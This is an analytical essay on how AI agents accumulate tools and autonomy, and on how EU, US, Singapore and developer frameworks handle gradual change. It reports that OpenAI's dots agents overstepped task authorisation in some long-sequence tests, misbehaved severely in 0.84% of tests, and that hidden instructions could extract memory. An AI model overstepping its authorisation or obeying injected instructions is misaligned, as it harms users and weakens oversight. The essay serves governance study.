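Under Measure 1.2, providers should run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define. These can depend on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) or affordances (such as the tools the model can use), among other things. A provider could therefore retest a model whenever it gives the model a new kind of tool. It could also choose triggers that scaffolding doesn't affect, such as the amount of training.

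Before releasing a model, the provider gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the provider to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities or affordances through access to additional tools, and in how AI systems integrate the model. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

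"Materially" here means enough to affect whether the justification still holds. Providers therefore don't have to write a new report for every bug fix, but the code sets no numerical threshold. Suppose a provider treats a rise of ten points on a cybersecurity test as material. It adds a browser, a notes file and a scheduler, one at a time, and each raises the score by four points. If the provider judges each addition separately, it never updates the report, although the score has risen by twelve points.

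A careful reading of Measure 7.6 avoids this, because the test is whether the report's justification still holds, and the report describes the model before all three additions. But the code doesn't specify how to add up minor changes, so the result depends on whether the provider keeps comparing the current system with the one in the report.

Measure 7.6 provides some protection by setting a time limit. Providers should update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, but a provider that had added three tools could hardly claim this exemption. They are also exempt if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

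The deadline also stops applying once a model is no longer among the provider's most capable, even if customers still use it. A helpdesk, for example, may use the same model for two years and keep adding software to it. Material changes would still require an update, but the provider would first have to learn about them.

| Change | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
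| The developer releases a much more capable model | Published analysis when it releases the model | Assessment before release | Full assessment before release |
| The developer adds scaffolding to a released model | No specific trigger; next Risk Report within six months | Assessment if the model could reach a new threshold and the old reports no longer apply | Assessment and updated report if the change is material |
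| The developer makes many minor additions | Next Risk Report | Should count together, but no fixed date for checking | Should count together; six-monthly update for the most capable models |
| A customer adds scaffolding | No specific trigger | No specific trigger, though OpenAI monitors new techniques | Updated report if the provider has grounds to think the change is material |

### Why a training-compute threshold doesn't move

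Under the AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that a computer performs. A common approximation for a language model's training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just under the threshold.

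A developer that then gives this model a browser, a notes file and a loop changes neither N nor D. Running the loop takes more compute, but this is inference compute, which the threshold doesn't count. Even if the developer trains the model further to use the new tools, with 1% as much compute as the original training, the total rises only to about 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Yet if the tools improved performance on some tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, the model would perform those tasks like one trained with 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

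Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds based on training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Training compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Calculating it also costs far less than a thorough evaluation. Heim and Koessler recommend using it as a first filter to identify models worth examining, but accept that it is an imperfect measure of risk and shouldn't determine the safeguards by itself.

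This is a good defence of using the threshold as a first filter. The most capable models are already far above 10<sup>25</sup>, so new scaffolding couldn't change their classification, and the code's other triggers apply to them. A rule based on tools would also be hard to use as a first filter, because almost any model can be given tools and the number of tools is a poor measure of the danger. The threshold is weaker for models just below it, because their providers don't have the code's duties to reassess them. The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold based on, among other criteria, the tools it can access, but somebody has to bring the model to the Commission's attention.

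Developers don't have to adopt the legal threshold for their own purposes. OpenAI relies on compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, but not in its *Preparedness Framework*.

### Two products that OpenAI assessed with their tools

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research the web, operate a browser, run commands in a terminal and read from connected services such as email. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI assessed the product together with these tools. It was the first release that OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

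OpenAI also considered what the tools could do together. It had the agent ask users for confirmation before consequential actions, and left out ChatGPT's memory feature at launch because an attacker might use hidden instructions to extract what the memory contained. A reviewer who assessed memory and browsing separately could miss this risk. However, OpenAI had trained a new model for the product, so the case doesn't show whether it would have reassessed an existing model after giving it new tools.

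OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, on 29 September, added an appendix to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about a product called dots. Dots are always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, contacts people by email and text message, and often delegates tasks to subagents. Astra already powered Codex, so the main change was the scaffolding around the model.

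OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings, High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, without repeating its tests of dangerous capabilities. This is reasonable for cybersecurity, where Astra was already at the highest level, but less obviously reasonable for biology, where one route to the Critical level involves connecting the model to tools. The appendix gives no separate rating for AI self-improvement, the third category that OpenAI tracks, although an agent that works for long periods and delegates tasks might be more useful for research.

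By contrast, OpenAI did retest how the agent behaved and whether the safeguards still worked. The agent misbehaved severely in 0.84% of the difficult workplace tests, slightly less often than when Astra ran in Codex. Dots also had stricter instructions about when to ask for confirmation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the other scaffolding. When permissions or the scope of a task changed partway through, dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the test explicitly changed a permission.

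The most relevant result for gradual change comes from a test of long task sequences. Dots received a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one, and had to work out what each task authorised. Testers found moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between and 19.7% with ten. They found no severe breaches.

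Some increase is inevitable because more tasks give more opportunities for a mistake. If each task carried the same independent risk *q*, the first result would give 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>7</sup> = 0.086, so *q* would be about 1.3%. Twelve tasks would then produce overreach in about 14% of samples. The observed rate is higher, which suggests the risk per task may grow as history accumulates, though the difference could be chance. A test of Astra on single tasks would not have revealed either effect.

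The internal report on these safeguards went to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership approved the launch. So the framework led to a new review of scaffolding around an existing model when the scaffolding was part of a prominent new product. But OpenAI released Dots all at once and under their own name. The two cards don't show what OpenAI would do if it added the same features to an existing product one at a time over a year.

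### Scaffolding that the developer can't see

Many businesses, like the helpdesk company, send requests to a model and write their own scaffolding instead of using a finished agent from the developer. The developer sees only separate requests, so it may not know that the scaffolding has changed, and so may have no grounds to update a report.

Testing with the best available scaffolding covers much of this gap for catastrophic risks. If OpenAI's testers couldn't get a model to carry out a cyberattack, a helpdesk's ten-call loop is unlikely to get the same model to do it. But outsiders sometimes build better scaffolding than the developer has. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced research results best with CORE-Agent, which isn't an Anthropic product. Customers also have specialised data and equipment that a developer's testers may lack, such as a laboratory's robots.

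The developer's assessment is much less useful for ordinary harms. The helpdesk company can't tell from the model's biology and cybersecurity results, even perfect ones, whether its assistant will pay refunds that it shouldn't. The model's risk report stays accurate without an update when the company adds the refunds assistant in change 8.

A developer could make its assessments more useful to customers by publishing the conditions of each test: the tools, the limits on calls and tokens, whether memory carried over between tasks, and which actions needed a person's approval. The helpdesk company could then compare those conditions with its own inventory. If the developer had tested the model only on single tasks with a person approving every email, the company would know the results don't cover an assistant that keeps notes for months and writes to customers at night.

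## What the law counts as a new or changed system

Developers write their own safety frameworks and largely decide when to apply them. The EU's AI Act is binding, and it covers finished products such as the helpdesk assistant as well as the models inside them. But it doesn't define an agent, so a company can't use it to determine which release turned a product into one.

### How the AI Act covers agents

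Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that operates with some level of autonomy, may adapt after release, and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect its surroundings. The helpdesk assistant fits this definition at release 0, when it only summarises tickets, and still fits it after change 8. The European Commission likewise says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category and that the existing definitions cover them, though it calls its thinking about agents "only preliminary".

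The legal duties attached to a system depend mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it, or puts it into use, under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the helpdesk company is both provider and deployer.

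The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside assessment under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, judging creditworthiness or law enforcement. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

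### When a change requires a new assessment

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if

U and (C or P)

where U means that the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, C that the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, and P that it alters the purpose the provider assessed.

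Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current user. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't trigger this requirement, much like changes under the FDA's change control plans. Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that such changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Schnurr adds that, under the Commission's general guide to product law, providers needn't repeat tests on parts that a modification doesn't affect.

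Article 25 covers changes by other companies. A deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it had clearly said that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't appear to require the company making the change to tell the original provider about it.

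None of these high-risk rules apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Systems on the market or in use by then are exempt from the rules until their designs change significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company could therefore release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and not carry out a conformity assessment until its next significant design change. The Omnibus doesn't define "significant", so a long series of small changes raises the same difficulty here as under Article 3(23).

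The Commission promised two sets of guidelines, one on substantial modification and one on responsibilities under Article 25, in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. There was no sign of either by August 2026. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Comments on the draft were due by 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

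### The helpdesk assistant

Answering customers and paying refunds are not among the purposes in Annex III. If the helpdesk assistant isn't high-risk, it has no conformity assessment to compare a change with, and the test for substantial modification doesn't apply to any of the eight changes. The company can then take the assistant from summarizing tickets to paying refunds unattended without the Act requiring a reassessment.

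The result would be different if change 8 had connected the assistant to a system that decides which customers may pay in instalments. The engineering would be almost the same as for refunds, but judging a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III purpose, so the company could become the provider of a high-risk system.

Some lighter duties do apply. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty matters to customers from change 6, when the assistant starts answering them without an employee.

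Data protection law also applies, because the assistant processes customers' personal details. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority issued guidance on agents in February 2026 that adopts a version of Meta's Rule of Two. The helpdesk assistant breaks this rule from change 6 onward. The authority also wants companies to separate an agent's memory by user and purpose and to limit how long they keep it, which would affect the notes file in change 3.

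Nannini and colleagues nevertheless find that no EU law requires anyone to check before release that a stand-alone software agent outside the high-risk categories won't harm people in normal use. The General Product Safety Regulation probably doesn't cover pure software, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity.

### A recruitment assistant with the same powers

Suppose a software company sells an assistant that ranks applications for shop jobs. A recruiter starts every run and reads every application before deciding. The system is high-risk from release 0. In the conformity assessment, the provider describes this arrangement and foresees none of the later changes. The table gives one plausible reading of the law, since neither guidelines nor court decisions have settled these questions.

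| Change | What the recruitment assistant does from then on | What the change could affect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the employer's job descriptions | Accuracy, slightly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Reads earlier applications and staff records | Data quality, accuracy for different groups | Likely, if the provider never tested such data |
| 3 | Keeps notes on recruiters' corrections | Accuracy, logging | Possible |
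| 4 | Makes repeated tool calls until it has a shortlist | Human oversight, robustness | Possible |
| 5 | Sends invitations and rejections after a click | Cybersecurity, perhaps purpose | Possible |
| 6 | Sends rejections that it classes as clear without a click | Human oversight | Very likely |
| 7 | Starts when an application arrives; a weekly sample check replaces the remaining clicks | Human oversight | Very likely |
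| 8 | Passes applicants to a second assistant that interviews them by chat | Purpose, human oversight, data quality | Very likely |

Change 6 is the clearest case because the original assessment relied on a recruiter reading every application. The legal test covers this change because human oversight is one of the requirements, but a rule limited to new tools would miss it.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. Schnurr thinks a retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it extended a similar tool to internal promotions, fed it performance reviews and added video analysis. But Schnurr finds it unclear whether the retailer would need a new assessment if it only used the tool for more kinds of job, retrained it on recent applications or lowered the cut-off for the shortlist. Even when a vendor replaces the underlying model, the change may or may not be a substantial modification.

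If the employer changed the system itself, it would become the provider under Article 25 as soon as it made a substantial change. Its personnel department might add a few connections through a settings page without realising that the employer was taking on the duties of a software manufacturer.

Change 8 also raises the question of how many systems there are. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with three subordinate agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the provider also markets the subordinate agents separately.

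The Act is also unclear about whether small changes add up. Its definition refers to "a change", but the baseline is the initial conformity assessment rather than the last release. As with the EU's Code of Practice, the result depends on whether the provider judges each update separately or compares the current system with the original assessment.

The comparison with the assessment fits the wording better, and the required monitoring after release should reveal a large cumulative change either way. But no provision states how to combine changes. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of smaller updates has become a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' costs. Such a check would bring the fixed-baseline rule into EU law.

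It would have to cover connected systems too. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that rating to advise on anaesthetic doses and watch for complications. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But the ratings now mean something different, so the other systems may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

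### How companies can stay below the line

Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first conformity assessment, because later changes foreseen in that assessment aren't substantial modifications. The recruitment company could include all eight changes in its first assessment.

This is good practice if the company tests the full system before applicants encounter it, but it is avoidance if the assessment only mentions that the assistant "may gain additional tools". The Act doesn't specify how detailed a foreseen change must be, which makes the missing guidelines especially important. For most Annex III purposes, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, and outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems on that list. The same company can therefore write the broad plan, decide that a change fits it and approve the result.

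A provider can also argue that its system was never high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including those that only prepare for a human decision. If release 0 had summarised applications instead of ranking them, the provider might have claimed this exemption. There would then be no assessed baseline, and the provider would have to notice for itself when the assistant began to do more than prepare for a human decision. Authorities can challenge a wrong classification, and Osborne Clarke warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

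A company may also try to avoid high-risk classification through its wording of the intended purpose, for example by selling a general assistant under terms that forbid customers from using it for recruitment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), those terms would not be enough if the company's examples or marketing promoted recruitment. A product presented as suitable for almost anything could also count as high-risk unless the provider consistently excluded high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, even in their final form.

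Sometimes an AI system comes to be used for a high-risk purpose that nobody chose. Personnel staff may start using a general assistant to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. An agent with access to a whole company's systems might begin sorting applicants as part of a larger task. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that somebody deliberately changed the purpose.

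### The argument about untraceable drift

Even a carefully written conformity assessment may not cover what an agent learns in use. Nannini and colleagues distinguish several kinds of change. Choosing among documented tools, or adapting to the conversation so far, does not count as modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. Retraining the model on data from use may be a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it. The hardest case is emergent drift, for example when stored memory gradually changes how the agent behaves.

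Suppose the recruitment assistant records that several applicants from one town turned down jobs because of the commute. Months later, it ranks everyone from that town lower. No software release caused this change, and the provider may not know when it began.

From such cases, Nannini and colleagues argue as follows.

1. The provider of a high-risk system must be able to show that it still meets the requirements.
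2. If nobody recorded the agent's earlier memory, tools and rules, the provider can't distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation between runs.
3. The provider then can't show that the agent still behaves as assessed, or decide whether a substantial modification has occurred.
4. A high-risk agent with untraceable drift therefore can't meet the Act's requirements.

The conclusion excludes only agents whose drift is untraceable. Nannini and colleagues recommend saving dated versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set limit. For the recruitment assistant, keeping old copies of the notes file would be an easy first step.

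A provider could also dispute the third step. It might detect the unfair ranking by tracking how many applicants from each town reach the shortlist, without finding the note that caused it. That would still be evidence about compliance. But this works only if somebody thinks to compare towns, whereas saved notes let an investigator look for causes that nobody anticipated.

Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding. Since the Omnibus, their argument applies to such agents only from December 2027, so it does not describe a current ban. They also found that the draft technical standards didn't cover delegation between agents, memory that builds up across sessions or tools that an agent discovers while running. A provider could follow those standards and still have no agreed way to assess changes 3 and 8.

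They see a deeper conflict with EU product law, which developed around separate events such as software updates. The law usually treats a modified product as new only if somebody makes the modified version available, which does not happen when an agent drifts during use. Article 43(4) partly resolves this by covering modified systems that stay with their current users. It remains unclear whether a shift that nobody made counts as "a change".

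### Whether it is still the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats substantial modification as a test of whether a changed system is still the same system. The Act's preamble supports this reading, since it describes a substantially modified system as a new AI system.

In Ferrario's account, a system has a function F, a profile P of commitments that define proper functioning (on accuracy, fairness or human oversight, for example), and a level L at which it meets them. It remains the same system between times *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> if

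F(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = F(*t*<sub>2</sub>), P(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = P(*t*<sub>2</sub>) and L(*t*<sub>1</sub>) = L(*t*<sub>2</sub>)

The conformity assessment records the system's function and commitments, and monitoring after release tracks how well the system meets those commitments. When the recruitment assistant starts sending rejections without a click, its function may stay the same, but it no longer has the commitment that a recruiter reads every application, so it is a new system. The drift against applicants from one town doesn't change the function or commitments, but the assistant meets its commitment to fairness less well.

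This is a useful way to organise a review because the provider must write down the commitments. It is difficult to decide how much variation to allow in L. If any difference counts, every small fluctuation in accuracy creates a new system. Ferrario avoids this by allowing an overall measure that isn't sensitive to minor drops.

But a test that ignores small differences can break a basic rule of identity: if A is the same system as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Suppose a provider ignores accuracy differences of up to three percentage points, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, then to 86% and 84%. Each version counts as the same as the one before, but the last is six points below the original. The test therefore works only if the provider compares every version with a fixed baseline.

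Ferrario also asks when two copies existing at the same time count as one system. If two offices use the recruitment assistant and each builds up its own notes file, the copies may soon rank the same applicant differently. The Act has no explicit test for whether one conformity assessment covers both. The Omnibus refers to systems of the same "type and model" in setting out which existing products may stay outside the new rules, but it doesn't define those terms.

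A system may also keep the same legal identity but not behave as its users expect. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that providers can retrain or recalibrate a system, or redesign its interface, without a new conformity assessment, even though each change can affect how much users should rely on the results.

### The case for technology-neutral law

Nannini and colleagues explain that lawmakers chose to regulate AI systems by their functions, not their architecture, so that they wouldn't have to revise the definition with each new design. This choice is sensible because people disagree about what an agent is. If the Act applied only to models that run tools in a loop, a company could argue that an exchange through customers' mailboxes isn't a loop. The Act would also fail to cover harmful programs that aren't agents, such as one that rejects job applicants with a single call to a model.

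The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI", without defining it, in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessment body is qualified to examine. The codes don't determine which systems are high-risk.

The helpdesk assistant is the best argument against relying on purpose alone. It can now write to customers and trigger payments, but its purpose never falls under Annex III, so the Act requires no new assessment. Adding a definition of "agent" wouldn't solve this unless lawmakers also attached duties to it, and those duties would apply to thousands of harmless products.

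For systems that are already high-risk, neutral wording can work if the guidelines are specific enough. Schnurr recommends that they list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including external tools, agent scaffolding, changed safety filters and new human oversight arrangements. Such a list would cover most of the recruitment assistant's eight changes without anyone having to decide when it became an agent. Schnurr also wants routine updates to stay exempt so that providers aren't afraid to improve their products. This concern is reasonable, but the paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in fewer reassessments.

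### Singapore and the United States

Singapore has addressed agents more directly. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to limit an agent's tools and autonomy, decide which actions need a person's approval, and keep monitoring the agent after release. A company that followed this advice would probably discuss changes 6 and 7 to the helpdesk assistant before making them. But the framework is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty, however many changes accumulate.

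The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Nannini and colleagues report that it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its January request for public comments covered hidden instructions, poisoned data, governance controls and ways to identify agents. Standards for identifying agents could help a company trace a refund through several assistants. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and a request for comments imposes no duties.

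California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, binds developers of frontier models but not companies that build products on them.

| Instrument | Binding? | Does accumulated change trigger anything? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A new assessment after a substantial modification, with no explicit rule for adding up small changes |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | No legal duty |
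| NIST's work on agents | No | No legal duty |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for frontier developers | Further training counts towards the law's threshold; a substantially modified model needs a new report |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the original training and 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> for each of two later rounds, the total is 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the model crosses the threshold even though neither later round is large. Tools, memory and loops don't add to the total unless the developer trains the model further to use them.

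A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law leaves large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could include major new scaffolding in its criteria, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require this. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if they consider every recent change too small to report.
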